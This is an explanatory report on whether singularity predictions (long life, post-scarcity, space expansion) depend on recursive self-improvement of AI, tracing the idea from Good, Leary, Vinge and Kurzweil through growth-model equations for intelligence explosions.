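# Recursive self-improvement and the long-run future: do the singularity, long life, abundance and space expansion all depend on it?

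## What singularity predictions say, and how self-improvement entered them

A technological singularity is a hypothetical future point after which technology changes so fast, or comes from minds so much more capable than human ones, that people living today could hardly recognise the result. Writers who expect a singularity often expect three other developments too. Medicine would advance so quickly that a person's remaining life expectancy rises by at least one year per calendar year, which advocates call longevity escape velocity. The economy would reach post-scarcity, where most material goods cost so little that supply no longer limits ordinary consumption. People or their machines would expand into space, first to settlements near Earth and later to other stars.

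These predictions concern computing, biology, economics and spaceflight, and the idea that usually links them is self-improving intelligence. Machines that design better machines would speed up invention of every kind, and that would lead to long life, abundance and space expansion. However, some of the best-known people to make these predictions based them on other arguments.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

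The British statistician Irving John Good made the argument for self-improving machines three times in six years. In a research report for IBM, Good (1959) imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one. He wrote that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. The result would be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

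Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the steps. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard and then, at many times the expense, one with that of a human baby. For a small percentage more, they could build one with that of a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Medicine would then make great advances every month. Good already worried about overpopulation once disease had gone and unemployment once robots had arrived, and guessed that it would all happen in 1978. An editor of the volume added in brackets at the end that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make any progress on them.

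Later writers quote the version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

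Good's argument doesn't justify the word "unquestionably." If his premises are right, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better successor, but they don't establish how much better it would be or how long the design would take. If each gain is smaller than the one before, machines can keep designing better successors forever while their intelligence levels off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes Good's sentence and rejects the inference because new ideas may become harder to find, or some scarce input may hold back the loop. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied a premise that would rule out such diminishing gains. According to Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Chalmers's version of the proof assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate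 increase in the capacity to design the next generation of AI. Whether this assumption holds is an empirical question, and nobody had data on it in 1965.

### SMI²LE: the same hopes with a different engine

In the 1970s Timothy Leary, a former Harvard psychologist and the best-known advocate of LSD, combined three of the hopes in one slogan, SMI²LE, which stood for Space Migration, Intelligence Increase and Life Extension. The Outline, an online magazine, traces its first publication to Leary's 1974 book *Terra II*. *Timothy Leary SMI²LEs at Carl Sagan* (McCray, 2013) describes it as the agenda Leary promoted after leaving jail in 1976, which borrowed from the physicist Gerard O'Neill's plans for colonies in orbit. O'Neill was careful to keep his distance. Leary also put the slogan at the front of *Neuropolitics*, a book from those years, and listed its three parts as "The Tactics of Evolution".

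Intelligence plays a surprisingly small part in this scheme. *Space Migration*, a surviving typescript of one of Leary's talks, explains how the parts depend on each other. Life extension has to wait for space migration, since people who stopped dying would otherwise crowd the planet and fight over the longevity pill. Migration in turn needs some increase in intelligence, or the settlers would take their boredom with them. But Leary thought intelligence rises mainly because people migrate, since new and open environments switch on unused circuits of the nervous system. His evidence was that several astronauts had come home changed. Abundance would also come from space, where he held that energy and raw materials had no limit. Leary's scheme thus combined long life, abundance and settlement of the solar system, with migration as the driving force and no thinking machines. He predicted flatly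 that more than half of his audience would live in, work in or visit an orbital habitat within a decade or two.

Leary's ally Robert Anton Wilson gave intelligence a larger role, though he still meant human intelligence. In *Human Intelligence Increase*, Wilson (1980) expected more change in the next 40 years than in the previous 4,000 because of a "V function", which stood for, among other things, the intensification of intelligence and the increase of information.

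### Vinge's superhuman minds and Kurzweil's curves

The mathematician John von Neumann introduced the word "singularity" to the subject. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in the 1950s about accelerating technical progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word its present meaning in a NASA symposium paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, Vinge argued, people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

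Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer, or a large network might "wake up" together with its users. Links between people and computers might grow so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He compared what would follow to an earlier change in evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can run through possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at far higher speed would outpace us in the same way. They would also create still more intelligent minds, on a still shorter time scale. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so four years of that window remain.

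Vinge also described how the world would look if he was wrong. The growth of computing hardware would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. There would be powerful machines but no runaway. He wrote that this would look like a golden age and would also be an end of progress.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his predictions on trends. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that any evolutionary process, including technology, speeds up exponentially because it uses the methods of one stage to create the next. Success also attracts more resources, he argued, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises. His main evidence was a plot of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The computing speed that a fixed sum could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between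 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. From this and similar series, Kurzweil concluded that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he predicts that in 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can, and that the Singularity will come in 2045.

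Self-improving minds appear late in Kurzweil's essay. Once progress has produced scientists who are a thousand times more intelligent than today's and think a thousand times faster, Kurzweil reasons, they will find ways to become more intelligent still. By then, growth along the curve has already produced most of the change he predicts. He says that growth rates stay finite and that the break in history exists only from the viewpoint of unaided humans. This differs from singular growth, in which a quantity in a model reaches infinity at a finite date.

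That essay makes all four predictions, but they depend on self-improvement to different degrees. Kurzweil treats the human lifespan as an exponential trend, with annual gains of a few days in the eighteenth century, almost half a year by 2001, and more than a year within another decade. He also treats economic growth as a trend, with its rate doubling roughly every decade. Only his prediction about space relies on intelligence rather than a trend. He predicts that nonbiological intelligence will saturate the matter near its home planet and then spread outward at close to the speed of light.

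### Three schools

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) was annoyed that people conflated these ideas, and he sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future brings more change than an equal stretch of the past | Progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart |
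| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and create a future different in kind | Only an equally intelligent mind could foresee what a superhuman one will do, so the future beyond that point is unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can design still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and the rise reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

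The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. For example, a forecast that extends today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both of the other schools. The event-horizon school holds that no one can forecast beyond that arrival, and the intelligence-explosion school expects progress to depart from the old trend once minds run at the speed of transistors.

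Only the intelligence-explosion school depends on self-improvement. Accelerating change also involves feedback, but it comes from technology as a whole and would continue even if nobody ever improved on the human brain. An event horizon requires only one step beyond human intelligence, while an intelligence explosion requires each step to lead to further ones. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if each fission triggers more than one other on average and dies out if it triggers fewer. Later models have the same threshold of one in their growth equations.

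The division works better for claims than for people. Vinge, whom Yudkowsky classes under unpredictability, also calls the "intellectual runaway" the essence of the Singularity, and Kurzweil's enhanced scientists are part of a self-improvement loop too. The word's meaning has since shifted. Yudkowsky holds that it originally meant Vinge's event horizon, whereas Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, writes that "singularity" is now a common name for the intelligence explosion. Anyone who learns the word in that later sense will naturally assume that every singularity prediction depends on self-improvement, including those that Leary and Kurzweil based on something else.

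### What counts as recursive self-improvement

According to Cunningham and colleagues, Yudkowsky popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and may have coined it. They also complain that writers use it inconsistently. In this report, it means a process in which AI, possibly with human help, builds better AI, which then helps build still better AI.

In the loosest sense, recursive self-improvement includes any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which covers almost all technology. Accurate machine tools cut the parts for more accurate machine tools, and engineers design computer chips on computers. In such cases the technology makes people more productive, but people still supply the ideas. In the stricter sense, what improves is the technology's ability to do the research, which it then uses to make further improvements. The boundary is blurred, since an AI system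 that only writes routine code for a human researcher is much like a machine tool, and it becomes less like one if it also chooses the experiments.

At the other extreme, some writers reserve the term for AI that needs no human help. Usage can shift within months, even around a single company. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* applied the term to AI helping to speed up AI research, which the AI company Anthropic said it was beginning to see. A month later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used "full recursive self-improvement" for systems that could entirely build their own successors, which is still a forecast. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, told Axios there was a better than 60% chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

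Full automation of AI research and a self-reinforcing loop are separate conditions. Cunningham and colleagues call AI research automatable when AI can improve AI at least as much as human researchers can at the same cost. Companies might still employ human researchers because of regulation or slow adoption. Even without human researchers, progress might not accelerate if each advance made the next one hard enough. AI that does only part of the research already creates a self-reinforcing loop, though perhaps a weak one.

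A program that rewrites its own code does not necessarily improve. Some computer viruses alter their code only to escape detection, which Yampolskiy classes as self-modification. Real improvement can also stop quickly, as in Yampolskiy's example of an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%. After a few more passes the gain is zero, and the compiler is faster but no better at finding improvements.

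Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, put this distinction into a formula:

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

X is the thing being improved, such as a model or the software around it, k numbers the versions, and Φ is the feedback on how well version k performed. I is the improver, the mechanism that proposes changes, tests them and keeps the good ones. If I stays fixed while X gets better, the improvement is repeated but not recursive. It becomes recursive when I also changes, so that version k + 1 comes with a better method for producing version k + 2. In AI development today, the improver is a mixture of researchers, AI systems and computers. Yampolskiy calls such mixed cases indirect recursive self-improvement, but hesitates to call them *self*-improvement while the humans on the team stay as they are. The definition above includes them because leaving them out would exclude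 most of what has happened so far.

Yampolskiy also describes a true recursively self-improving system as one that, in theory, escapes diminishing returns. This definition assumes that progress won't slow down, but a self-improvement loop can exist and still slow down, so the case in which it doesn't should have a separate term. In this report, an intelligence explosion is a period in which recursive self-improvement makes AI progress speed up by its own effect. Cunningham and colleagues call a similar idea "self-sustaining acceleration". They reserve "intelligence explosion" for singular growth, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time, which is a much stronger claim.

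### Intelligence amplification

Machines are one of several sources of additional intelligence. Good thought that if machine intelligence had a limit, the best hope for an explosive development of science would be specially bred men and women, who might then get past that limit. In 1965 he expected the greatest intellectual achievements before ultraintelligence to come from people and machines working very closely together. Vinge called this route intelligence amplification and thought it was probably easier than pure AI. His examples were mixed human-computer teams at chess tournaments, software that makes a committee more capable than its members, and the Internet.

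Here, intelligence amplification has the wider meaning of any increase in the intelligence available for research, whether in machines, people or groups. Recursive self-improvement is one way to get it. Others include better schools, drugs that sharpen attention, and more trained scientists. Any of these may speed up medicine or rocketry, but they form a loop only if some of the added intelligence goes into producing more intelligence, and quickly enough to matter. Raising a new generation of scientists, for example, is slow because it takes more than twenty years.

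### How developers make an AI model, and where the computing power goes

A modern language model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the developers' software has the network predict each next fragment of an enormous amount of text and adjusts the parameters to make the predictions slightly better. Developers then train the model further with worked examples, judgements of which of two answers is better, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

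Training compute is the computing power used to set a model's parameters. What a model can do depends largely on its training compute and the quality of its algorithms, and better algorithms can replace much of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that they reduced the compute needed by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, measured by the training time required to match the pretraining performance of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

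Experimental compute is the computing power researchers use to test whether new ideas work. AI companies often use a large part of their total computing power for these tests. Even a brilliant idea is of little use to them until someone has tested it, whether it came from a person or a machine.

Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model. AI companies use it to answer customers' questions and to run the internal AI systems that write code or plan experiments. With more of it, a company can run more copies of those systems at once or let each copy work longer on a problem.

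All three kinds of compute need chips, and new chip factories take years to build. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* therefore separates a loop that runs through AI software alone from slower loops that run through chip design and production. A software intelligence explosion would not need more hardware or more human researchers. It is the fastest version of Good's idea because the main delay in each round is training the next model.

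## The argument that one mechanism drives all the predictions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed most of these predictions together in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and he thought it would quickly develop almost any technology that people can now foresee. His examples include self-reproducing interstellar probes and the elimination of ageing and disease, both made possible by mature molecular manufacturing, which means building things molecule by molecule. He thought a superintelligence could also eliminate poverty. He expected it to produce more advanced superintelligence by designing better hardware and improving its own source code.

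In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that leading AI developers believe they have reached the singularity, meaning "the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution". A singularity in that sense depends on self-improvement by definition, but the claim that long life, abundance and space expansion also depend on it needs an argument.

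### Five premises

Few writers spell the argument out in full. It needs five premises:

1. Lack of invention holds back the predicted outcomes more than lack of resources or will.
2. The number and quality of researchers set the pace of invention.
3. Human research capacity cannot grow fast enough.
4. Self-improving AI can supply the missing capacity.
5. Its gains carry over from AI research to other fields.

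The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, relied mostly on premises 1 and 2 in its essay "Why Work Toward the Singularity". The essay, as excerpted in Technology Liberation Front's *singularity summit 09* (2009), argues that if people can see how more or faster human-style thinking would solve a problem, a smarter mind can probably solve it too. The Institute refused to set an upper limit on what such a mind could do, since any limit "could turn out to have a simple workaround". Its example of abundance was a million tons of bananas, produced on a whim with advanced nanotechnology.

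Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon gave a compact version of the argument for premise 4 in 2012, which Vinding quotes in *When Machines Improve Machines*. They argue that once programmers build an AI that designs AI better than people do, it has a reason to improve itself, and each time "it improves the intelligence that does the improving". The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the singularity hypothesis, describes it in similar steps, which end with machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than their creators. None of these steps involves medicine or rockets, so someone could accept them all without expecting people to live longer or settle space.

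Premise 5 has to connect the two. Bostrom calls faster progress in all other fields an "immediate consequence" of a superintelligence's skill at research, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson describes the underlying belief that intelligence is "a general elixir" for economic ailments.

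The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *Thinkism*, rejects premise 2 of the argument. He quotes a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI absorbs the Internet's unused computing power within hours, spends a few more hours working out how artificial proteins fold, and emails rush orders to peptide laboratories. Two days later the proteins arrive by courier and assemble themselves into a device that builds more advanced nanotechnology. Apart from the delivery, nearly all the delays in this story are thinking time. Kelly replies that no one can discover how cells age by reading the existing literature, because much of the necessary data does not exist yet. Collecting it requires experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Simulations help, but researchers must check them against real cells, whose processes take their own time.

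Economists also disagree about premise 2. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews two families of growth models. In the first, ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and progress is limited mainly by a shortage of researchers, so adding human or artificial researchers speeds it up. In the second, progress has other limits. Experiments may have to be done one after another, so that extra researchers cannot shorten the sequence, or companies may hold back because faster innovation would make each new product obsolete before it earned back its cost. If those limits are strong, even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers would not make growth explode.

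Premise 3 is hard to deny if "fast enough" means within a decade or two, because raising new scientists takes longer than that. But the premise includes no deadline, and without one it means only that people would take longer.

Each premise is tested at a particular link in the chain from AI to the predicted outcomes, and premises 2 and 5 are tested at the same link.

| Premise | Link that tests it | What would count against it |
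|---|---|---|
| 1. Invention is the limit | From faster science to longevity, post-scarcity and space expansion | Working technologies that people cannot afford or choose not to use |
| 2. Researchers set the pace | From faster AI research to faster science | Experiments that take just as long however many researchers there are |
| 3. Humans are too slow | Research at human pace | Steady progress towards the outcomes without self-improving AI |
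| 4. Self-improving AI supplies the capacity | From AI to better AI | A feedback loop that slows down as improvements get harder to find |
| 5. The gains carry over | From faster AI research to faster science | AI that improves quickly at AI research while laboratories and factories hardly speed up |

### Three senses of "depends on"

Even if all five premises are true, there is a gap in the argument. Premise 4 says that self-improving AI can supply the missing research capacity, but not that nothing else can. The premises therefore show at most that self-improvement would be enough to bring the outcomes about. "Depends on" suggests something stronger, and it can mean any of three things:

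- The outcome is impossible without self-improvement.
- The outcome comes much later without self-improvement.
- Self-improvement is the largest of several causes of the outcome.

Evidence that self-improving AI contributes most to a field's progress is not evidence that the field would fail without it. Suppose a treatment for ageing would take 40 years at today's pace of research. If self-improving AI made the research four times as fast and extra funding doubled its speed again, the treatment would arrive in 5 years. AI would be the larger of the two causes, but the treatment would still arrive in 20 years without it.

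Advocates often claim less than they seem to. Kelly points out that "Why Work Toward the Singularity" concedes that even humans could probably solve the difficulties "given hundreds of years to think about it". He thinks this line betrays a belief that thinking is all it takes. It also means the Institute is claiming only that humans would take longer. Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers had come to see even interplanetary empires as belonging to a post-human age. He expected superhuman minds to arrive before the empires did, but he wasn't claiming that people could never settle the planets by themselves.

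If life-extending medicine is delayed long enough, people alive today will never benefit from it. According to Kelly, Kurzweil was taking 250 pills a day in the hope of living to 2045, when he will be 97 and expects the Singularity to save him from death. If the medicine came in 2145 instead, Kurzweil would miss it, although humanity would still get it a century later.

### The technological completion conjecture

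In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) gives a reason to doubt that anything on the list requires self-improvement. His technological completion conjecture is that if scientific and technological development does not "effectively cease", humanity will obtain every important basic capability that technology could provide within physical laws and material constraints. He reasons that research can reach the same capability by many routes. Funding decisions affect which capabilities come first, but neglected ones become easier to develop as instruments and general understanding improve, until even a tiny effort is enough.

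Each prediction requires certain capabilities, such as repairing aged tissue. If the laws of physics rule out a capability, no amount of intelligence will achieve it. If they allow it, the conjecture implies that continuing research will eventually achieve it, with or without self-improving AI. Self-improvement can therefore affect when a capability arrives but not whether it is possible, so only the claims about dates can depend on it.

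The conjecture also implies that continued research will eventually produce self-improving AI, if it is possible. Research is therefore unlikely to go on forever without any machine ever improving itself. It is more useful to ask whether long life, abundance and space settlement would come before or after self-improving AI.

Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion about the economy. If it is possible to build machines that can do all work, however expensive they are, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying. This would happen even without rapid progress in AI, though it might take a long time.

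"Eventually" can mean a very long time. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues of how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the simplest case, where twice as many researchers do twice as much research, the estimate implies that cumulative research effort must grow eightfold for technology to double. Suppose all research so far equals 25 years of work by today's researchers. If their number stayed constant, the next doubling would take 175 years.

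Bostrom says the conjecture could be false in two ways. Some possible technology might be too difficult for even endless effort to produce, or people might never develop one that they could have developed. The first case would revive the claim of impossibility if the difficulty lay in human brains. Trammell and Korinek mention a model in which ideas get harder to find partly because a brain cannot consider large combinations of ideas at once. Some inventions might need a combination too large for any person or team to consider, so only a smarter mind would find them. However, none of the writers above shows that long life, abundance or space travel requires such an invention.

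The condition that research continues matters more. Extinction or a permanent collapse would end research, and a shrinking population might slow it almost to a stop. If research ends after the date when self-improving AI would deliver an outcome but before the date when human research would, the outcome is impossible without self-improvement, not just delayed. A 300-year delay makes little difference to a civilisation that does research for another 10,000 years, but if research lasts only another century, human research will end before it can deliver the outcome.

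The conjecture also covers only capabilities. Bostrom notes that obtaining a capability does not mean anyone will use it. A society might be able to settle Mars but decide not to, or have factories that make goods for almost nothing while most people still go without.

### AI that copies itself but never improves

A thought experiment can separate the effect of self-improvement from the effect of having far more researchers. Suppose AI equals the best human researchers in every field, and anyone with enough chips can run another copy cheaply. The AI never gets smarter, and each copy always needs the same amount of computing. Factories can make more chips, but the designs stay fixed, because AI that designed better chips for itself would be improving through its hardware.

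Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips of early 2026 alone could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years, though some of that growth came from better chip designs, which the thought experiment excludes. The virtual researchers would also have an advantage in quality, because an AI company could copy only its best model, whereas the average ability of human researchers has probably fallen as a larger share of people has gone into research.

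Still, copies that did nothing but research might change long-run growth surprisingly little. One of Trammell and Korinek's models comes close to the thought experiment. Machines do the research, their number grows with the economy, and production still needs people. With population growing at 1% a year and Bloom's estimate of the returns to research, the long-run rate of technological progress rises from about 0.33% to 0.5% a year. Another estimate of those returns, which allows for the falling average ability of researchers, implies a new rate of 1.5%. Before settling at its long-run rate, progress would be faster for a time while investment in automated research grew rapidly, and this could do a lot for medicine.

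Copying has a much larger effect once machines also do the physical work. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest model, growth then depends on how many machines one machine can build in a year. If each machine can build one a year, and the owners reinvest everything, the stock of machines doubles every year without any machine getting better. If that number rises, growth accelerates. So self-replication could produce abundance without self-improvement, though self-improvement would bring it sooner.

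Hanson came to much the same view years earlier. *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 1998) used a simple model to show that growth rates could rise tenfold or more once machines could replace human workers, although wages could fall as fast as computer prices. In a later article for *IEEE Spectrum*, he argued that very rapid growth does not require machines to become more intelligent, and gave three reasons to expect it. First, factories can make machine workers faster than people can raise and educate children, which by itself could double or quadruple growth rates. Second, computers get cheaper faster than the economy grows. Third, a booming economy would spend more on improving computers. The strict thought experiment allows only the first of these, so much of the speed in Hanson's forecast depends on better hardware.

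These conditions rule out an intelligence explosion by definition. They probably also rule out Vinge's unpredictable future, unless a large crowd of copies counts as a superhuman mind. Bostrom says the scientific community is not a superintelligence because it is not integrated enough to be one intellect, and the same would be true of copies working in separate laboratories. Abundance is the prediction most likely to still come true, provided that robots can do the physical work. Space expansion may still happen too. An interstellar probe that builds copies of itself does not need to build better ones, so improvement could stop once researchers had a working design.

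Long life is harder to judge. The copies would add millions of excellent researchers to biology, but they would still face most of the same waits for results from experiments on cells and trials in patients. If Kelly is right that those waits set the pace of research, they would limit self-improving AI too.

### If superhuman AI is the easy part

A minority of writers expect superhuman AI but doubt many of the other predictions. One reason is that the human brain shows human-level intelligence is possible with about 1.4 kilograms of tissue and roughly 20 watts. Evolution did not shape the brain for mathematics or programming, so engineers with far more energy and material have good reason to think they can beat it. There is no comparable example of a person living for centuries or of a self-sufficient city on another planet.

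*For FAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar complaint about molecular nanotechnology, which it judges less likely than human-level or superhuman AI. Bostrom derives both the interstellar probes and the end of ageing on his list from molecular manufacturing, so if that technology fails, each would have to be achieved in a separate way.

Vinding emphasises physical limits. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. Smarter people could improve the machines, but Vinding says that most already reach 15 to 40 percent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, which leaves room for one or two doublings at most. People could still build more machines, though. Trammell and Korinek note that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface,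 so there is room for many more. This is a good reply to Vinding on abundance, but it does little to support the prediction of longer lives, because extra power stations would not slow ageing.

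## How the feedback loop works

I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. Each improvement gives AI more capacity to find the next one, but the next one is usually harder to find. Whether an explosion follows depends on which effect is stronger. Economists had an equation for this decades before AI could do research, because human inventors face the same two effects.

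### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe technology in general. Several recent models of recursive self-improvement start from it, as the philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026):

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In these models, A is the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, the same chips do twice as much work of the same quality. dA/dt is how fast A rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

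The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number multiplies the rate by only about 1.5 (2^0.6), because some researchers repeat each other's work and others spend time on coordination.

The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

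(1/A) dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If β = 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls by a factor of about 1.4 (2^0.5) each time A doubles. If the first doubling takes one year, the second takes 1.4 years, the third 2 years and the fourth 2.8 years.

A growing research workforce can offset this. If L grows at a constant rate, A's growth rate eventually settles at λ/β times that rate. This ratio is the returns to research, r. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2, so a workforce that grows by 10% a year raises efficiency by about 12% a year. It also means that efficiency doubles 1.2 times for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which is all the work done so far. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses cumulative effort because a company that doubles its research staff overnight doesn't have software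 twice as good the next morning.

### Closing the loop

As long as people do the research, L doesn't depend on A, because better AI software doesn't produce more people. That changes once AI can do all of it. If a company has a fixed amount of computing power C for running AI researchers, its research labour is

L = CA

and doubling the efficiency doubles the number of researchers it can run. Substituting CA for L in Jones's equation gives

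dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and the growth rate becomes

(1/A) dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Efficiency now affects its own growth in two ways. The extra researchers multiply the growth rate by A^λ, but new ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by A^β. If r = λ/β is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, and each doubling comes sooner than the one before. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

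Here r always means λ/β. Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both quantities equal 1 when λ = β, but otherwise they usually differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, for example, λ/β is 1.2, while Ord's r is 1.1.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill illustrate the threshold with the history of world population. More people could farm more land and had more ideas for farming it better, so each doubling of the population more than doubled output on average. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and later doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. The acceleration ended because richer families have fewer children. Since 2000 the world has become much richer, but its population has grown by only about a third. The loop worked only while extra output led to extra people. In the AI model, L = CA means that extra efficiency always leads to extra researchers,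 but a company could use it to serve more customers instead.

### Two cases on either side of the threshold

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months. With β = 0.5, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last. The doubling times are 6 months, 5.6 months, 5.2 months and so on, and all of them together, infinitely many, add up to

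6 months / (1 − 0.933) ≈ 7.5 years

In the model, A reaches infinity at that date, so this is singular growth. The curve has a vertical asymptote, a line that it approaches ever more steeply but never crosses. With β = 0.7, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last, so the growth rate gradually falls.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1.2 | 0.86 |
| Time until A is about 1,000 times as high (10 doublings) | 3.7 years | 7.0 years |
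| Time until A is about 1,000,000 times as high (20 doublings) | 5.6 years | 21 years |
| In the long run | Infinite after 7.5 years | Keeps rising, but ever more slowly in percentage terms |

In the long run, a difference of 0.2 in β can determine whether software efficiency heads toward infinity or its growth slows down, but the difference matters much less at first. Even with β = 0.7, where growth slows down, the loop makes software 1,000 times as efficient in 7 years. A fixed number of human researchers starting at the same speed would need about 100 years, because each doubling would take them 1.6 times as long as the last. So a loop too weak to make progress accelerate can still bring an outcome forward by decades.

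The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. If λ and β were both half as large (0.3 and 0.25), r would still be 1.2, but the asymptote would be almost 15 years away instead of 7.5.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a different model with a similar threshold. Its reproduction number, like an epidemic's, measures how much further improvement each improvement leads to in the next development cycle, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Burtsev set the model so that, without feedback, AI reaches human level after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. Weak feedback, with a reproduction number always below 1, shortens these times to 21 and 74 years, and the strongest feedback shortens them to 4.5 and 5 years. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to show different patterns, so these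 times are not forecasts. In the model, fast progress alone isn't enough to tell how strong the loop is, because more money or more chips can speed up research without changing the reproduction number.

### Solomonoff's shrinking intervals

An older example reaches infinity with simpler arithmetic. Suppose that engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and that AI equal to those engineers takes over their work. After two years the computers are twice as fast, so the AI thinks twice as fast and does the next two years' work in one year. The doubling after that takes half a year, then a quarter:

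2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, computing speed becomes infinite after four years. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) calls this Solomonoff's law, after the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, and quotes a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. The doubling time keeps halving because the law assumes that the AI never duplicates work (λ = 1 in Jones's terms) and that ideas never get harder to find (β = 0).

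Solomonoff's own calculation, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), was more careful. It assumes that the cost of computing halves every four years at first, and that society spends a fixed sum each year on artificial computer scientists, who work alongside the human ones. If a year's spending could buy, at the initial price, as much research capacity as all human computer scientists have, the equations reach infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending they take 11 years, and with a hundredth 21.5 years. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the time to infinity less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from falling costs.

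Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity his calculation produced, writing that infinities in science usually show where equations stop being valid. The calculation assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper, and past cost reductions had required radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. He still thought that a scientific community 100 times as large was very likely within the 11 years.

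Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. A model with an asymptote can still be useful if it fits part of the path better than an exponential does. That part may be brief but cover an enormous range of capability. However, economists have tested these equations on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates of an intelligence explosion (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*).

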